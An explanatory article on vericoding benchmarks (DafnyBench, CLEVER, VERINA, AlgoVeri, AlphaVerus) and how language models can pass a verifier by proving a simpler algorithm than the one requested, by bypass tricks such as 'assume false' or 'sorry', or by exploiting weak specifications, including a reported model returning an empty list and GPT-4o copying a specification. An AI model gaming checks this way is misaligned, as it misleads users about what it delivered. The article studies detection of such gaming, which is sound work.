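# Algorithm substitution in verified code generation: language models that prove a simpler program than the one requested

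## Why a proof of correctness leaves the choice of algorithm open

In verified code generation, or vericoding, a language model writes a program together with a machine-checked proof that the program meets a formal specification. A formal specification states, in a language with exact rules, what the program may assume about its input and what it must guarantee about its output. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts vericoding with "vibe coding", where a model writes code from a description in ordinary language and the code may well contain bugs. Proofs are attractive because they cover every input that the specification allows, while a test tries only a handful.

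Algorithm substitution is a side effect of this arrangement. Suppose someone asks for merge sort and the model writes bubble sort, which is easier. The checking software accepts the program because bubble sort does sort. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms, gives this pair as the reason for adding a second check after the proof. The proof is genuine and the program always returns the right answer, but by a different method from the one requested. Whether that matters depends on why the person named the algorithm. If they wanted speed, it matters a good deal, because on a list of n items bubble sort takes on the order of n² steps and merge sort takes on the order of n log n.

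### The parts of a verified program

A verified program has three parts: a specification, an implementation and a proof. The specification consists of preconditions, which the caller must make true before the program runs, and postconditions, which the program must make true by the time it returns. The implementation is the code that runs. The proof is everything else in the file that helps the verifier (the checking software) establish that the implementation meets the specification. None of the proof runs, so deleting it would not change the program's behaviour.

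In a vericoding task, the model receives a specification, the function's signature (its name and the types of its inputs and outputs), and usually a description in ordinary language. It fills in the implementation and the proof, and the verifier checks the file. If the verifier rejects the file, its error messages go back to the model for another try, up to some limit. On most tasks, Bursuc and colleagues gave each model five attempts. They counted a success when the verifier accepted the file and a separate filter found no known trick for switching the verifier off. They deliberately let the model change the program as well as the proof between attempts, partly so that it could move to an implementation that was easier to prove.

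If a task names an algorithm, the name is normally in the ordinary-language description, which the verifier never reads. In the main experiments of Bursuc and colleagues, the model did not get a description either, so it had no instruction about method to disobey. One can still compare its program with a reference algorithm, either the one the task names or the one the benchmark's own solution uses.

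### Dafny, Verus and Lean

Most of the evidence on substitution comes from three verifiers. Dafny is a programming language designed for verification. Its syntax includes contracts, in which `requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition. Verus similarly verifies programs in Rust, a language for low-level systems code. Both use an SMT solver for the logical reasoning, which is a program that automatically tries to determine whether a formula about integers, arrays or other data can be false.

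The solver cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and after each round. The solver then checks that the invariant holds on entry, that each round preserves it, and that the invariant and the loop's exit condition together imply the postcondition. To show that the loop ends, the programmer or the verifier must also find a quantity that shrinks every round and cannot shrink forever. According to the overview in the Verus guide, the solver often handles simple arithmetic automatically but usually cannot do a proof by induction, so the programmer has to write that out.

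Verus proofs take extra work because Rust's integers have a fixed width and can overflow, unlike Dafny's, which are unbounded mathematical integers. Whoever writes the proof has to convert between machine integers and mathematical ones by hand.

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant that mathematicians use heavily. Its user typically writes the program as a function, states its correctness as a theorem, and proves the theorem with tactics, which are commands that each turn the current goal into simpler goals until none remain. A small trusted core, the kernel, checks the proof. Zhao and colleagues describe a trade-off between Dafny and Lean. Dafny automates more, but its results depend on a large solver with a history of bugs, whereas Lean requires more explicit steps and leaves less to trust. The distinction is not quite sharp, since Lean can also work from loop invariants.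 Its reference manual describes a mode in which many of the resulting conditions are proved automatically and Lean tactics handle the rest.

### One specification, two programs

Take a sorted list and a target value, and find the first position whose value is at least the target. With the list 2, 5, 5, 8, 13 and target 6 the answer is position 3, counting from zero. With target 20 no value qualifies, and the convention is to return the length of the list, 5. In Dafny-like notation, where `|a|` is the length of the list `a` and `==>` means "implies", the specification is:

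```
method FirstAtLeast(a: seq<int>, t: int) returns (p: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i <= j < |a| ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures  0 <= p <= |a|
  ensures  forall i :: 0 <= i < p ==> a[i] < t
  ensures  forall i :: p <= i < |a| ==> a[i] >= t
```

The precondition is that the list is sorted. The postconditions require the answer to be in range, with every element before it below the target t and every element from it onwards at least t. This specification is strong because it allows exactly one correct answer for each input. If two positions p < q both satisfied it, a[p] would have to be both below t, because p comes before q, and at least t, because p is itself an answer.

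A linear scan starts at the left and walks until it meets a large enough value:

```
  p := 0;
  while p < |a| && a[p] < t
    invariant 0 <= p <= |a|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < p ==> a[i] < t
  { p := p + 1; }
```

The proof is short. On entry p is 0, so the second invariant holds because there are no elements to the left of p. Each iteration moves p past one element that the loop condition has just checked is below t, so the invariant still holds. When the loop stops, either p has reached the end of the list or a[p] is at least t. In the first case, the last postcondition holds because its range is empty. In the second, every later value is at least a[p], and so at least t, because the list is sorted. The proof uses sortedness only in this step, after the loop has ended. The loop terminates because |a| − p falls by one each iteration.

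Binary search keeps a window between `lo` and `hi` in which the answer must lie, looks at the middle, and throws half of the window away:

```
  var lo, hi := 0, |a|;
  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= |a|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < lo ==> a[i] < t
    invariant forall i :: hi <= i < |a| ==> a[i] >= t
  {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] < t { lo := mid + 1; } else { hi := mid; }
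  }
  p := lo;
```

On the five-element list with target 6, binary search reads position 2 (value 5, too small), then position 4 (13, large enough), then position 3 (8, large enough), and returns 3. The scan reads four values to reach the same answer, a difference nobody would notice. On a list of n values, however, the scan may need n comparisons, while binary search needs at most ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1, which is 20 for a million values.

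The faster program requires more proof. It needs an invariant for each side of the window. When it finds a[mid] below t, it discards every position from `lo` to `mid` after reading only a[mid], so the proof must show that the unread elements are below t as well. This requires using the fact that the array is sorted in every iteration, and the other branch needs the same argument in the opposite direction. The proof also depends on lo ≤ mid < hi, which follows from lo < hi only because integer division rounds down. Writing `lo := mid` instead of `lo := mid + 1` can make the loop run forever once the window has shrunk to a single element. The official guide to Dafny warns about this mistake and sets it as an exercise. A Dafny walkthrough by LEAP at Chapman calls the algorithm notorious for hiding subtle bugs. In Rust, computing the midpoint also needs care because lo + hi might overflow.

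The wording of the specification can add to the difficulty. Verus' *Example*, a page of the official guide that works through a binary search, defines sortedness as above, for any two positions i ≤ j. If it had used the equivalent definition that each element is at most the next one, the solver would have hit its resource limit. Binary search jumps across many positions at once, so its proof needs the order of distant elements, and deriving that from the order of neighbours takes a separate proof by induction. The scan would also need that fact for this specification, but only once, at the exit.

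In an example this small, the gap is only a few lines of proof, but it widens as the algorithm becomes more complex. Zhao and colleagues point to red-black trees, search trees that stay balanced by colouring their nodes and rearranging them after an insertion. It is relatively easy to prove that one rearrangement keeps the values in order, but hard to prove a whole insertion correct, because the proof has to show that the entire tree keeps a balance property. If a specification requires only a set that supports correct membership tests, an unbalanced tree or even a plain list meets it without the balance proof.

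### Why the verifier cannot tell them apart

Changing one line of the binary search above, so that it probes the left end of the window (`mid := lo`) instead of the middle, turns it into a linear scan. The invariants stay the same and the proof still goes through. Bertrand Meyer writes more generally in Communications of the ACM that any rule for picking the probe inside the window gives a correct search, and that picking an end of the window gives sequential search. In the course slides *Binary Search*, Norvell (2020) likewise allows any probe strictly between the two bounds and recommends the middle for efficiency. The correctness argument therefore covers a whole family of programs, and it doesn't depend on probing the middle, which is what makes binary search fast.

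The proof that the loop ends does not require a fast algorithm. It needs a quantity that shrinks each round, and the size of that quantity limits how many rounds remain, but the verifier accepts any such quantity. The width of the window, hi − lo, works for both programs and allows up to n rounds. Meyer observes that for binary search the logarithm of the width also works, which turns the termination argument into a proof of performance. An author can choose to prove that stronger bound, but the specification of `FirstAtLeast` does not require it.

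In symbols, write Pre(x) for the precondition on an input x, Post(x, y) for the postcondition relating x to an output y, and C(x) for what the program C returns. A valid proof establishes that C terminates on every permitted input and that

for all x: Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, C(x)).

The Lean tutorial *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* gives essentially this definition in words. The formula refers to the program only through its output. If two programs return the same output for every permitted input, the formula is true of both or false of both, however differently they work inside. But one proof can be harder to find than the other, which favours the simpler program. Real specifications can restrict slightly more than the output. Dafny, for instance, lets the programmer list which parts of memory a method may modify. That would rule out a sort that overwrites something it should leave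 alone, but it would not limit the number of steps the sort takes.

Sometimes the specification itself contains a program. The Dafny guide defines the Fibonacci numbers by the textbook recursion, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and then asks for a method whose result equals `fib(n)`. Its answer is a loop that carries two running values, with three invariants. A one-line method that returns `fib(n)` would also pass, and its proof is immediate because the body is the same expression the postcondition requires. For n = 40, the loop runs 39 times, while the recursion makes about 331 million calls. Specification writers can partly prevent this by marking such definitions as "ghost", which makes them available to the proof but not to the running code. Bursuc and colleagues did this in Dafny and Verus but still expected models to borrow from the specification.

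The verifiers are working as designed. Dafny checks each method separately and lets callers rely on the contract alone, which keeps checking fast and lets a programmer replace a slow method with a quick one without changing the proofs of the code that calls it. According to the guide, the reader should assume that a call could reach "any one of the conceivable method(s)" meeting the contract. The same freedom lets a slow method replace a quick one. Zhao and colleagues happen to illustrate this in their appendix, where they print complete proofs of the search specification used here in all three languages, each using a linear scan. Apart from the function's name, `linear_search_lower_bound`, nothing in the contract refers to linear search, so a binary search with its own proof could replace the scan.

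### Substitution, bypass and weak specifications

People often file three different failures together as "gaming the verifier". The search task can produce all of them.

In the case described so far, algorithm substitution, the prompt asks for binary search, but the model writes a linear scan and proves it correct. The proof is valid and guarantees correct output, so the program would satisfy a prompt that asked only for a correct search.

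In a proof bypass, the verifier accepts a program without a proof that it is correct. For example, the model might write `p := 0` and then `assume false`, which tells the verifier to take a contradiction as given. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the verifier accepts the postconditions, even though the program wrongly returns 0 for the list 2, 5, 5, 8, 13 and target 6. In Lean, the usual device is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Benchmark designers can catch much of this automatically by searching the model's text for forbidden keywords and locking the specification against edits. Bursuc and colleagues did both. They also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in the next, which would comment out the part of the specification in between, but they report that this never happened.

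If a specification is weak, a useless program can have a valid proof. Without the last postcondition of `FirstAtLeast`, which covers values from p onwards, a program that always returns 0 is provably correct, because 0 is in range and there is nothing before position 0 to check. The Dafny guide has a similar example, a method for absolute values whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative, which a constant 0 satisfies. Benchmarks contain such specifications by accident. In one Lean task that Bursuc and colleagues reproduce, the program was meant to sort a list and remove duplicates. One clause required a value to be in the result exactly when it was in the input and occurred once in the result. Both sides of that condition are false for every value when the result is empty, so a model returned the empty list and proved it correct. Zhao and colleagues found that the same benchmark's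 Dafny and Verus versions of a harder problem, the longest increasing subsequence, required only that the answer lie between 0 and the length of the input, so returning 0 would pass.

Weak specifications are common enough to complicate any count of the other failures. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and data source, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. The samples were small and included only tasks that a model had solved, so the rates across the whole benchmark could differ.

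A longer list of forbidden keywords stops more bypasses, and restoring the missing postcondition rules out the program that always returns 0. Neither change excludes the scan, because the scan returns the only answer the full specification allows for each input. Excluding it requires inspecting the code itself, as the AlgoVeri judge does, or adding the algorithm's running time or structure to the specification.

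## What the benchmarks of 2024 and 2025 could and could not detect

Most benchmarks of 2024 and 2025 did not check which algorithm a program used. This hardly mattered for some of them, because they gave the model a finished program and left it no algorithm to choose. When the model wrote the program itself, the benchmark usually counted an accepted proof as a success, whatever algorithm the program used.

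### Finished programs and free ones

In *DafnyBench* (2024), the model adds proof hints to an existing program rather than writing an algorithm. Each task is a verified Dafny program with the hints, meaning the assertions and loop invariants, deleted from the body of the code. The model has to add hints until Dafny accepts the file, with no markers showing where the old ones were. For the search task in the previous section, it would receive the binary search without its invariants. A linear scan would be easier to prove, but the task doesn't call for a new program.

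In *DafnyBench*, an attempt succeeds if Dafny verifies the result, the preconditions and postconditions are intact, and the model has not used `{:verify false}` or `assume false`. These conditions do not explicitly require the executable code to stay the same, so a model that ignored the instructions and rewrote the program under the same contract could apparently still pass. When Bursuc and colleagues reran the benchmark's 782 tasks in 2025, the best single model solved 89%, up from 68% in June 2024. Models had become good at proving a given algorithm correct, but these results do not show what they do when they can choose the algorithm.

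Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues (2024), in *VerMCTS*, gave the model that freedom. Their method builds a program piece by piece, trying out continuations and dropping those the verifier rejects. A finished program earns a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and −1 if not. They tested it on 15 small problems in Dafny and Coq, another proof assistant, where the model writes both the functions and the lemmas about them. To check that the model had proved the right lemma, they added one of their own whose proof relies on the model's.

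This procedure does not compare methods, and some of the lemmas do not even determine the output. One problem requires a function that reverses a list, with proofs that the result is a permutation of the input and that applying the function twice restores the original, but a function that returns the list unchanged also has both properties.

### Specifications that nobody can run

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is designed to block one shortcut, copying the program out of the specification. It consists of 161 Lean problems adapted from HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python exercises. The model first writes a specification from a description in ordinary language and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. A problem counts as solved only if Lean accepts both proofs.

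One exercise is to decide whether a list is a palindrome whose elements add up to at most w. In Lean, the specification of this condition can be an expression that the computer evaluates, and GPT-4o copied that expression into the program. Its proof only had to unfold the definitions and simplify, because the program and the specification contained the same expression.

CLEVER therefore uses non-computable specifications, which state a property through quantifiers and logical connectives that Lean cannot simply evaluate. For the Fibonacci numbers, a computable specification contains the recursion itself, while the non-computable one defines a relation between positions and values that determines the correct answers but contains no procedure to run. In this relation, position 0 has value 0, position 1 has value 1, and if positions n and n + 1 have values f₁ and f₂, then position n + 2 has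 value f₁ + f₂.

Copying an executable specification is algorithm substitution whenever the reference algorithm works differently from the specification. People write specifications to be easy to read and check, and the clearest definition of a result is often a slow way to compute it, like the recursive Fibonacci definition in the previous section. Copied code is also nearly trivial to prove correct, which makes this substitution about as easy as any for a model to make.

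Copying the specification doesn't always produce a worse program. For the palindrome, testing the two conditions directly is about as good a method as any. One Dafny task that Bursuc and colleagues reproduce asks how many multiples of x lie between a and b, and the specification defines the answer by a short formula with divisions. The formula is an ordinary function, not a ghost function, so the program can call it. A loop that tested every number in the range would be slower and harder to prove correct. Whether copying does damage depends on whether the specification happens to contain a fast definition.

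CLEVER's rule stops a model from copying the specification, but it does not exclude slow programs. A model can take the recursion from the last clause of the Fibonacci relation, write it as a function and prove it correct by induction. Bursuc and colleagues, who included CLEVER's problems in their own benchmark, print GPT-5's solution to a variant in which each number is the sum of the previous four. A plain recursion would have met that specification. Although the prompt had not asked for speed, GPT-5 kept four running values and updated them once per step, so the program takes about n steps. It then proved an invariant covering all four values. One example selected for publication can't show how often models do this, but it does show that they don't always write the slow program when the specification allows it.

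The rule also has costs. Some functions have no useful description apart from the procedure that computes them. Thakur and colleagues left out an exercise on MD5, a checksum, whose specification would have had to spell out the computation (they also found no suitable Lean library). And rewriting a specification so that nobody can run it may weaken it. Write P for "the list is a palindrome" and S for "the sum is at most w". The rewritten palindrome specification, as they print it, has four clauses:

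- result ⇒ P
- result ⇒ S
- not P ⇒ not result
- not S ⇒ not result

"A ⇒ B" is equivalent to "not B ⇒ not A", so the four clauses amount to two. Neither requires the result to be true. A program that always returns false satisfies both, though the original, computable version would have rejected it. The sorting task that a model solved by returning an empty list, described in the previous section, also came from CLEVER.

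CLEVER gave models less opportunity to switch to an easier algorithm because the evaluation fixes the program before the model starts the correctness proof. If the proof fails, the model can retry only the proof, so it would have to foresee the difficulty to benefit from a simpler algorithm. There were also few verified programs to inspect. The most successful approach certified 14 implementations, and no approach solved more than one of the 161 problems from end to end.

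*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adopted a similar rule for 189 Lean tasks, writing each reference specification so that a model cannot use it directly as the solution. It grades programs and proofs separately, using tests for the former and Lean for the latter. With one attempt per task, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and a successful proof for only 3.6%.

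With a gap that wide, a model could benefit from choosing programs that are easier to prove. A code score based on tests doesn't reward that choice, but it wouldn't detect a slow program either. The median task has five tests with valid outputs, and the example Ye and colleagues print uses a five-element array, on which nearly any algorithm finishes at once.

### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues published a much larger benchmark in September 2025, with 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They reported that at least one of nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model solved 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. The Lean figures exclude about 4,000 tasks from an older benchmark, which the team reported separately because weaker specifications allowed more trivial solutions.

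The team's definition of a task allows for documentation, which may include pseudocode for a prescribed algorithm, but they withheld the documentation in the main experiments. Their prompts include lengthy rules against proof bypasses but don't ask for an efficient program. Unlike in CLEVER, a model whose binary search failed on the first attempt could submit a linear scan on the second, and it would count as an ordinary success.

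In a side experiment on the VERINA tasks, the team added the plain-language descriptions. The share of tasks that at least one model solved fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus, and the team concluded that the descriptions brought no significant improvement. They compared only the pass rates, although the descriptions would have allowed them to check whether each verified program did what was asked.

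In the benchmark results, longer solutions were less likely to verify, which is one indirect sign of pressure towards simple programs. But harder tasks tend to need longer solutions, so the correlation alone does not show that a model would have done better by simplifying.

The benchmark's quality checks targeted other problems. A language model compared each translated specification with its source, but did so before anyone had written a solution. The team also inspected a sample of successes by hand, looking for behaviour that could count as cheating. A slow program with a valid proof would not obviously qualify, since the task names no method. The team did notice trivial programs where the specification was weak, but judged them correct responses to the task as written.

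### Longest increasing subsequence, specified three ways

The textbook problem of finding a list's longest increasing subsequence shows how much depends on the wording of a specification. A longest increasing subsequence is the longest selection of elements, in their original order, in which each element is larger than the one before. The list [4, 1, 3, 2, 5] has two, [1, 3, 5] and [1, 2, 5], each of length 3.

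The usual method is dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Let L(i) be the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends at position i of the list a. Then

L(i) = 1 + max { L(j) : j < i and a[j] < a[i] },

where the maximum counts as 0 if there is no such j. In the example, L takes the values 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the answer is the largest of them. For n elements this requires n(n − 1)/2 comparisons between pairs. A much cruder method lists every subsequence, throws out those that are not increasing, and takes the greatest length that remains. A list of n elements has 2ⁿ subsequences. For n = 40 that is about 1.1 trillion, against 780 comparisons for dynamic programming.

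Zhao and colleagues print the specifications from the vericoding benchmark next to their own. The older Dafny and Verus versions only require a result between 0 and the length of the list. In the Dafny file, the placeholder the model is supposed to replace is `result := 0`, which already satisfies the contract. Passing this task therefore doesn't show that a program solves the problem, let alone which algorithm it uses.

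The Lean version from the same benchmark requires the correct answer, but it defines that answer by a computation. The computation starts with the empty subsequence and, for each element of the array, doubles the collection by adding a copy of every subsequence so far with the new element attached. It then keeps only the increasing subsequences, and the result must equal the length of the longest one.

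Lean can run every step of this computation, so a model could paste it into its program and return the largest length in the list. The proof would then need only two general facts about the maximum of a non-empty list, that it belongs to the list and that no member exceeds it. It would involve no reasoning about increasing subsequences.

The dynamic programming solution needs a nontrivial proof. If an increasing subsequence ends at position i and has more than one element, removing its last element leaves a subsequence that ends at some earlier position j with a smaller value. That shorter subsequence has at most L(j) elements, so the original has at most L(j) + 1. The proof must also show that a subsequence of length L(i) exists, and it must connect both results to the doubling procedure in the specification. The exponential program has a much easier proof here. CLEVER's rule against computable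 specifications would have excluded this postcondition.

Zhao and colleagues require the true maximum in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Under their specification, the returned length must be the length of some list of positions, in increasing order, that picks out increasing values, and no longer list of positions may do so. They state this with quantifiers and avoid recursive definitions in all their dynamic programming tasks, so a model has no program to copy from the specification.

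Enumeration of all 2ⁿ subsequences still satisfies the specification, because it returns the same number as dynamic programming for every list. But the model would have to write the enumeration itself and prove that it misses no valid subsequence, which makes the shortcut much less attractive. It is not obvious whether enumeration or dynamic programming would then be easier to verify. Zhao and colleagues do not report a model using enumeration on this task.

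### AlphaVerus and the comparison with a source program

One system, *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024), did examine the algorithm. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck wanted a model that writes verified Rust, but found fewer than ten public repositories of Verus code for it to learn from. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to translate programs from *DafnyBench* into Verus. Translations that passed all the checks became examples in the prompts for the next round, so the system could improve without retraining.

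In a translation task the reference algorithm is simply the one in the Dafny source. The search for a verified translation nevertheless gives the model a reason to abandon it. When a candidate fails, AlphaVerus explores possible repairs and scores each one by

s = (n_ver − α·n_err − β·n_warn) / (n_ver + n_unver),

where n_ver and n_unver are the numbers of functions that the verifier has and has not verified, n_err and n_warn are the numbers of errors and warnings, and α and β set the penalties. A program with two verified functions, one unverified function and one error scores (2 − α)/3. If a repair completes the missing proof, the score rises to 1. It also rises to 1 if the repair replaces the difficult function with a simpler one that verifies.

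Aggarwal and colleagues therefore put every verified candidate through three filters. String matching catches bypasses such as `assume(false)`. An "exploit model" generates trivial solutions to the translated specification, such as an empty array. If the verifier accepts one, the specification is too weak and the system discards the translation. A comparison model evaluates whether the "specifications and algorithms" of the source and the translation match in intent and structure. It produces several evaluations, and the system discards the translation if enough are negative.

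AlphaVerus compares the algorithms, so a merge sort translated as a bubble sort ought to fail. Its designers made the check strict because a bad translation that passed would serve as an example for later ones, and they feared that the errors would multiply.

Still, the check relies on a language model's judgment, which is not proved correct. It also gives one verdict on the specification and the algorithm together, so counting rejections would not show how many were substitutions. And it applies only to translation. Aggarwal and colleagues then tested the model on writing programs from human-written specifications, and it solved 33% of a Verus version of HumanEval. That test had no source program for comparison, so the model could use any algorithm it could prove met the specification.

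So at least one group was screening verified programs for a changed algorithm by December 2024. Among the benchmarks and systems discussed here, the first explicit counts came in February 2026, when Zhao and colleagues reported how many programs passed the verifier and how many of those also passed a check on the algorithm.

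## AlgoVeri: 77 textbook algorithms and a judge that checks which one was written

AlgoVeri tests how well language models write textbook algorithms. The verifier checks whether each program meets its specification, and then a language model judges whether it implements the requested algorithm. Zhao and colleagues released the benchmark in February 2026 and presented it later that year at ICML, a machine learning conference.

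### The same contract in three languages

The 77 tasks cover data structures (heaps, segment trees, red-black trees), sorting, graph algorithms, dynamic programming, greedy algorithms and some mathematics, such as Gaussian elimination for solving systems of equations. Zhao and colleagues meant the tasks to be harder than standard coding interview questions. The harder ones require a proof about a whole structure. For example, Tarjan's algorithm finds groups of graph nodes that can all reach one another, and its proof must track which nodes the program has visited.

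Each task comes in Dafny, Verus and Lean, with definitions, preconditions and postconditions that mean the same in all three. AlgoVeri matches them so that the languages can be compared fairly, even though this makes some of the Lean versions look unnatural to a Lean user. The matching also helps in studying substitution, because a bubble sort that satisfies the contract in one language satisfies it in the others. If a model substitutes more often in Dafny than in Lean, the reason isn't a looser Dafny contract.

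Experts in formal methods wrote and reviewed the specifications by hand. The team preferred this to validating them with tests, because testing requires turning statements about all values into something a computer can run, which may weaken them. They note that Harmonic, a company that develops AI for mathematics, reported errors in 10% of VERINA's specifications despite such tests. For a selection of hard tasks, the team also proved in Lean that each clause is free of contradictions and that removing any clause would allow unwanted behaviour. For example, a sorting specification that doesn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input accepts any sorted list.

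These precautions make it less likely that a useless program passes, but they hardly narrow the choice of algorithm. In the maximum-flow task, for example, the input is a network in which every link has a capacity, and the program must return the largest amount that can flow from a node s to a node t. The specification requires that some flow with the returned value exceed no capacity and lose nothing at the nodes in between, and that no valid flow have a larger value. These requirements determine the answer completely.

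The task requires the Edmonds-Karp algorithm. It repeatedly finds a path from s to t with the fewest links among those with spare capacity, and sends as much along it as will fit. The older Ford-Fulkerson method can use any path with spare capacity, so it may take many more rounds. Suppose s has links to a and b, both of those have links to t, all four links have capacity 100,000 (the most the task allows), and a link from a to b has capacity 1. Edmonds-Karp finishes in two rounds, but Ford-Fulkerson takes 200,000 rounds if it keeps choosing paths through the middle link, because each round then moves only one unit. Both return a flow of 200,000, so both satisfy the contract.

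As with the longest increasing subsequence, the specification would also permit brute force. A program could try every whole-number assignment of flow to the links and keep the best valid one. With only ten links of capacity 9, there are ten billion assignments to try. Proving this program correct would avoid the hard part of the Edmonds-Karp proof, which is showing that the flow can't be improved once no path has spare capacity.

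### The repair loop

The tested model receives general instructions, a description of the problem in ordinary language, and an incomplete file. In Dafny and Verus, the file has a fixed section of definitions, a fixed specification, and empty sections for helper functions, lemmas and code. The Lean file has a similar layout. The model is instructed to work out why its solution is correct, plan the implementation and proof, and return the complete file with the fixed parts unchanged.

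If the verifier rejects the file, the model gets the error messages and a request to revise "the proof". But it has to send back the whole file, so it can also rewrite the algorithm. Most models had 15 rounds for each task, and GPT-5.3 Codex had eight. The team also gave the open-weight models ten separate runs of 15 rounds each.

Much of the stronger models' success came from repair. Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its pass rate in Dafny between the first attempt and the last round, while GPT-OSS-120B typically stopped improving by the third round. In Dafny, Gemini fixed most of its syntax and type errors early, and nearly all the remaining failures were failed proofs. The incentive to substitute a simpler algorithm is strongest at this stage. The error message might concern an invariant that the solver can't establish, and switching to a program that doesn't need the invariant removes the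 error.

A simpler algorithm probably helps less with Gemini's typical errors in the other two languages, though a shorter program still leaves fewer places for mistakes. In Verus, Gemini was still making syntax and type errors in the last rounds, and in Lean it often cited lemmas that don't exist.

Zhao and colleagues don't report whether models changed algorithms between rounds, so their results don't show whether a model wrote an easier algorithm from the start or switched to one after several failures.

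### The filter's prompt

Once the verifier accepts a program, AlgoVeri sends it to the judge with the description. The prompt presents the program as a student's answer that has already compiled, and the judge must decide whether it satisfies the "semantic requirements" of the problem. According to the prompt, a description may require a particular approach that preconditions and postconditions can't express, as when a task calls for quicksort and a student submits a bubble sort.

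The prompt also bans library calls. Even a built-in quicksort doesn't count for a quicksort task, because the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can verify standard algorithms from scratch. The judge should also look for proof bypasses, such as `sorry`, `admit`, an empty function body, or a call to verified functions whose implementations are missing. The judge writes an analysis and ends with a single YES or NO. If it leaves either out, it receives a second prompt to correct the format.

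A NO can therefore mean that the program uses an easier algorithm, calls a library, or has no real proof. Someone who wanted a fast, correct sort would probably be happy with a library's quicksort, but would be badly misled by a program whose proof assumes its own conclusion. Bursuc and colleagues caught bypasses with an automatic search for forbidden text. Running such a search first would have left AlgoVeri's judge with less to check and made its rejections easier to interpret.

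In Lean, the rule about `sorry` could cause mistakes. Some of the Lean files contain `sorry` in their fixed sections, where the team left out simple proofs that a definition terminates. The tested model's prompt includes a note that these are intentional. The judge's prompt lists `sorry` as a trick without this exception, so a judge that followed it literally would reject a legitimate solution in one of these files. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether this ever happened.

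### What the tested model is told

The tested model is given different rules, nearly all of them about bypassing verification. The Dafny prompt forbids `assume`, `verify false`, `axiom`, `extern` and `expect`, and the Verus and Lean prompts have their own lists. Each prompt also tells the model not to try to bypass the compiler, even if it can't implement or verify the code.

The published template has no rule telling the model to keep to the requested algorithm even when it can't prove that algorithm correct, and it doesn't mention that a judge will read the program afterwards. It also leaves out the ban on library calls. This could matter in Lean, whose library already contains a merge sort with theorems about its correctness. A model that used them would break none of the rules in its template, but the judge's prompt would still call for a NO.

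The task description can name the algorithm to write. In the Dafny and Verus versions of the maximum-flow task, the empty code section also contains the comment "Implement and verify the Edmonds-Karp algorithm here". (The Lean version has only a placeholder there.) Writing a different algorithm in these cases goes against an instruction. Some tasks are less clear. For the longest increasing subsequence, the comment names "the LIS algorithm", which identifies the problem but not a method.

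The rest of the template mostly emphasizes the proof. It describes the job as providing a complete proof of the expected properties, and a bubble sort with a valid proof fits that description. The repair messages add to this emphasis because they contain only the verifier's errors. For example, a model that has written Edmonds-Karp and has one invariant left to prove in round six could keep working on the invariant or replace the program with a simpler one. The loop ends when the verifier accepts either version, and nothing in the loop penalizes the replacement.

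The judge reads the program only after the loop ends, and its verdict doesn't go back to the model. A rejection therefore shows that the model didn't deliver the requested algorithm under these instructions, but the model might have done so if given the judge's analysis and one more round.

Other designers have moved the check earlier, to when the program is being planned or written. In *Maestro* (2026), a system of cooperating agents for Lean, the coding agent is prompted not to make a program slower "merely to simplify its proof". *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans the program and the proof together and rejects any plan that violates the task's instructions about the algorithm. Li and Yang were on the AlgoVeri team.

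### How reliable is the judge?

The AlgoVeri paper doesn't name the model that serves as judge or report any comparison between its verdicts and those of human readers. Zhao and colleagues describe the judge as a "sanity check" and the verifier as the primary authority. But their main scores, such as 40.3% for Gemini 3 Flash in Dafny, count only programs that passed both, so mistakes by the judge can change them.

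The judge can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance lets through a program that should have failed, which raises the final score and makes substitution look rarer than it is. A false rejection throws out a faithful program, which lowers the score and makes substitution look more common. Write V for the number of programs the verifier accepted and U for the number of those that deserve a NO. If the judge wrongly accepts a fraction a of the bad programs and wrongly rejects a fraction r of the good ones, the expected number of rejections is

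R = (1 − a)·U + r·(V − U).

Suppose a model has 40 verified programs on the 77 tasks, and ten of them should get a NO. A perfect judge rejects those ten, leaving a score of 30 out of 77, or 39%. A judge that misses half of the bad programs but makes no other mistakes rejects five, and the score rises to 45%. A judge that catches all ten but also rejects a fifth of the good programs rejects 16, and the score falls to 31%. Errors can also cancel out. If the judge misses three bad programs and rejects three good ones, the score is right even though six verdicts are wrong.

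With a sample of verdicts checked by hand, one could estimate both error rates and correct the count:

U = (R − r·V) / (1 − a − r).

This matters most where the judge rejects few programs. If all 20 of a model's verified programs are faithful, a judge with a 5% false rejection rate will still reject one on average, which would look like an occasional substitution.

Language models have had mixed results as judges elsewhere. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models whether 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions were correct. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, still often misjudged the code. It is now an old model, and its task was arguably harder than that of AlgoVeri's judge, which normally doesn't have to work out whether the program is correct.

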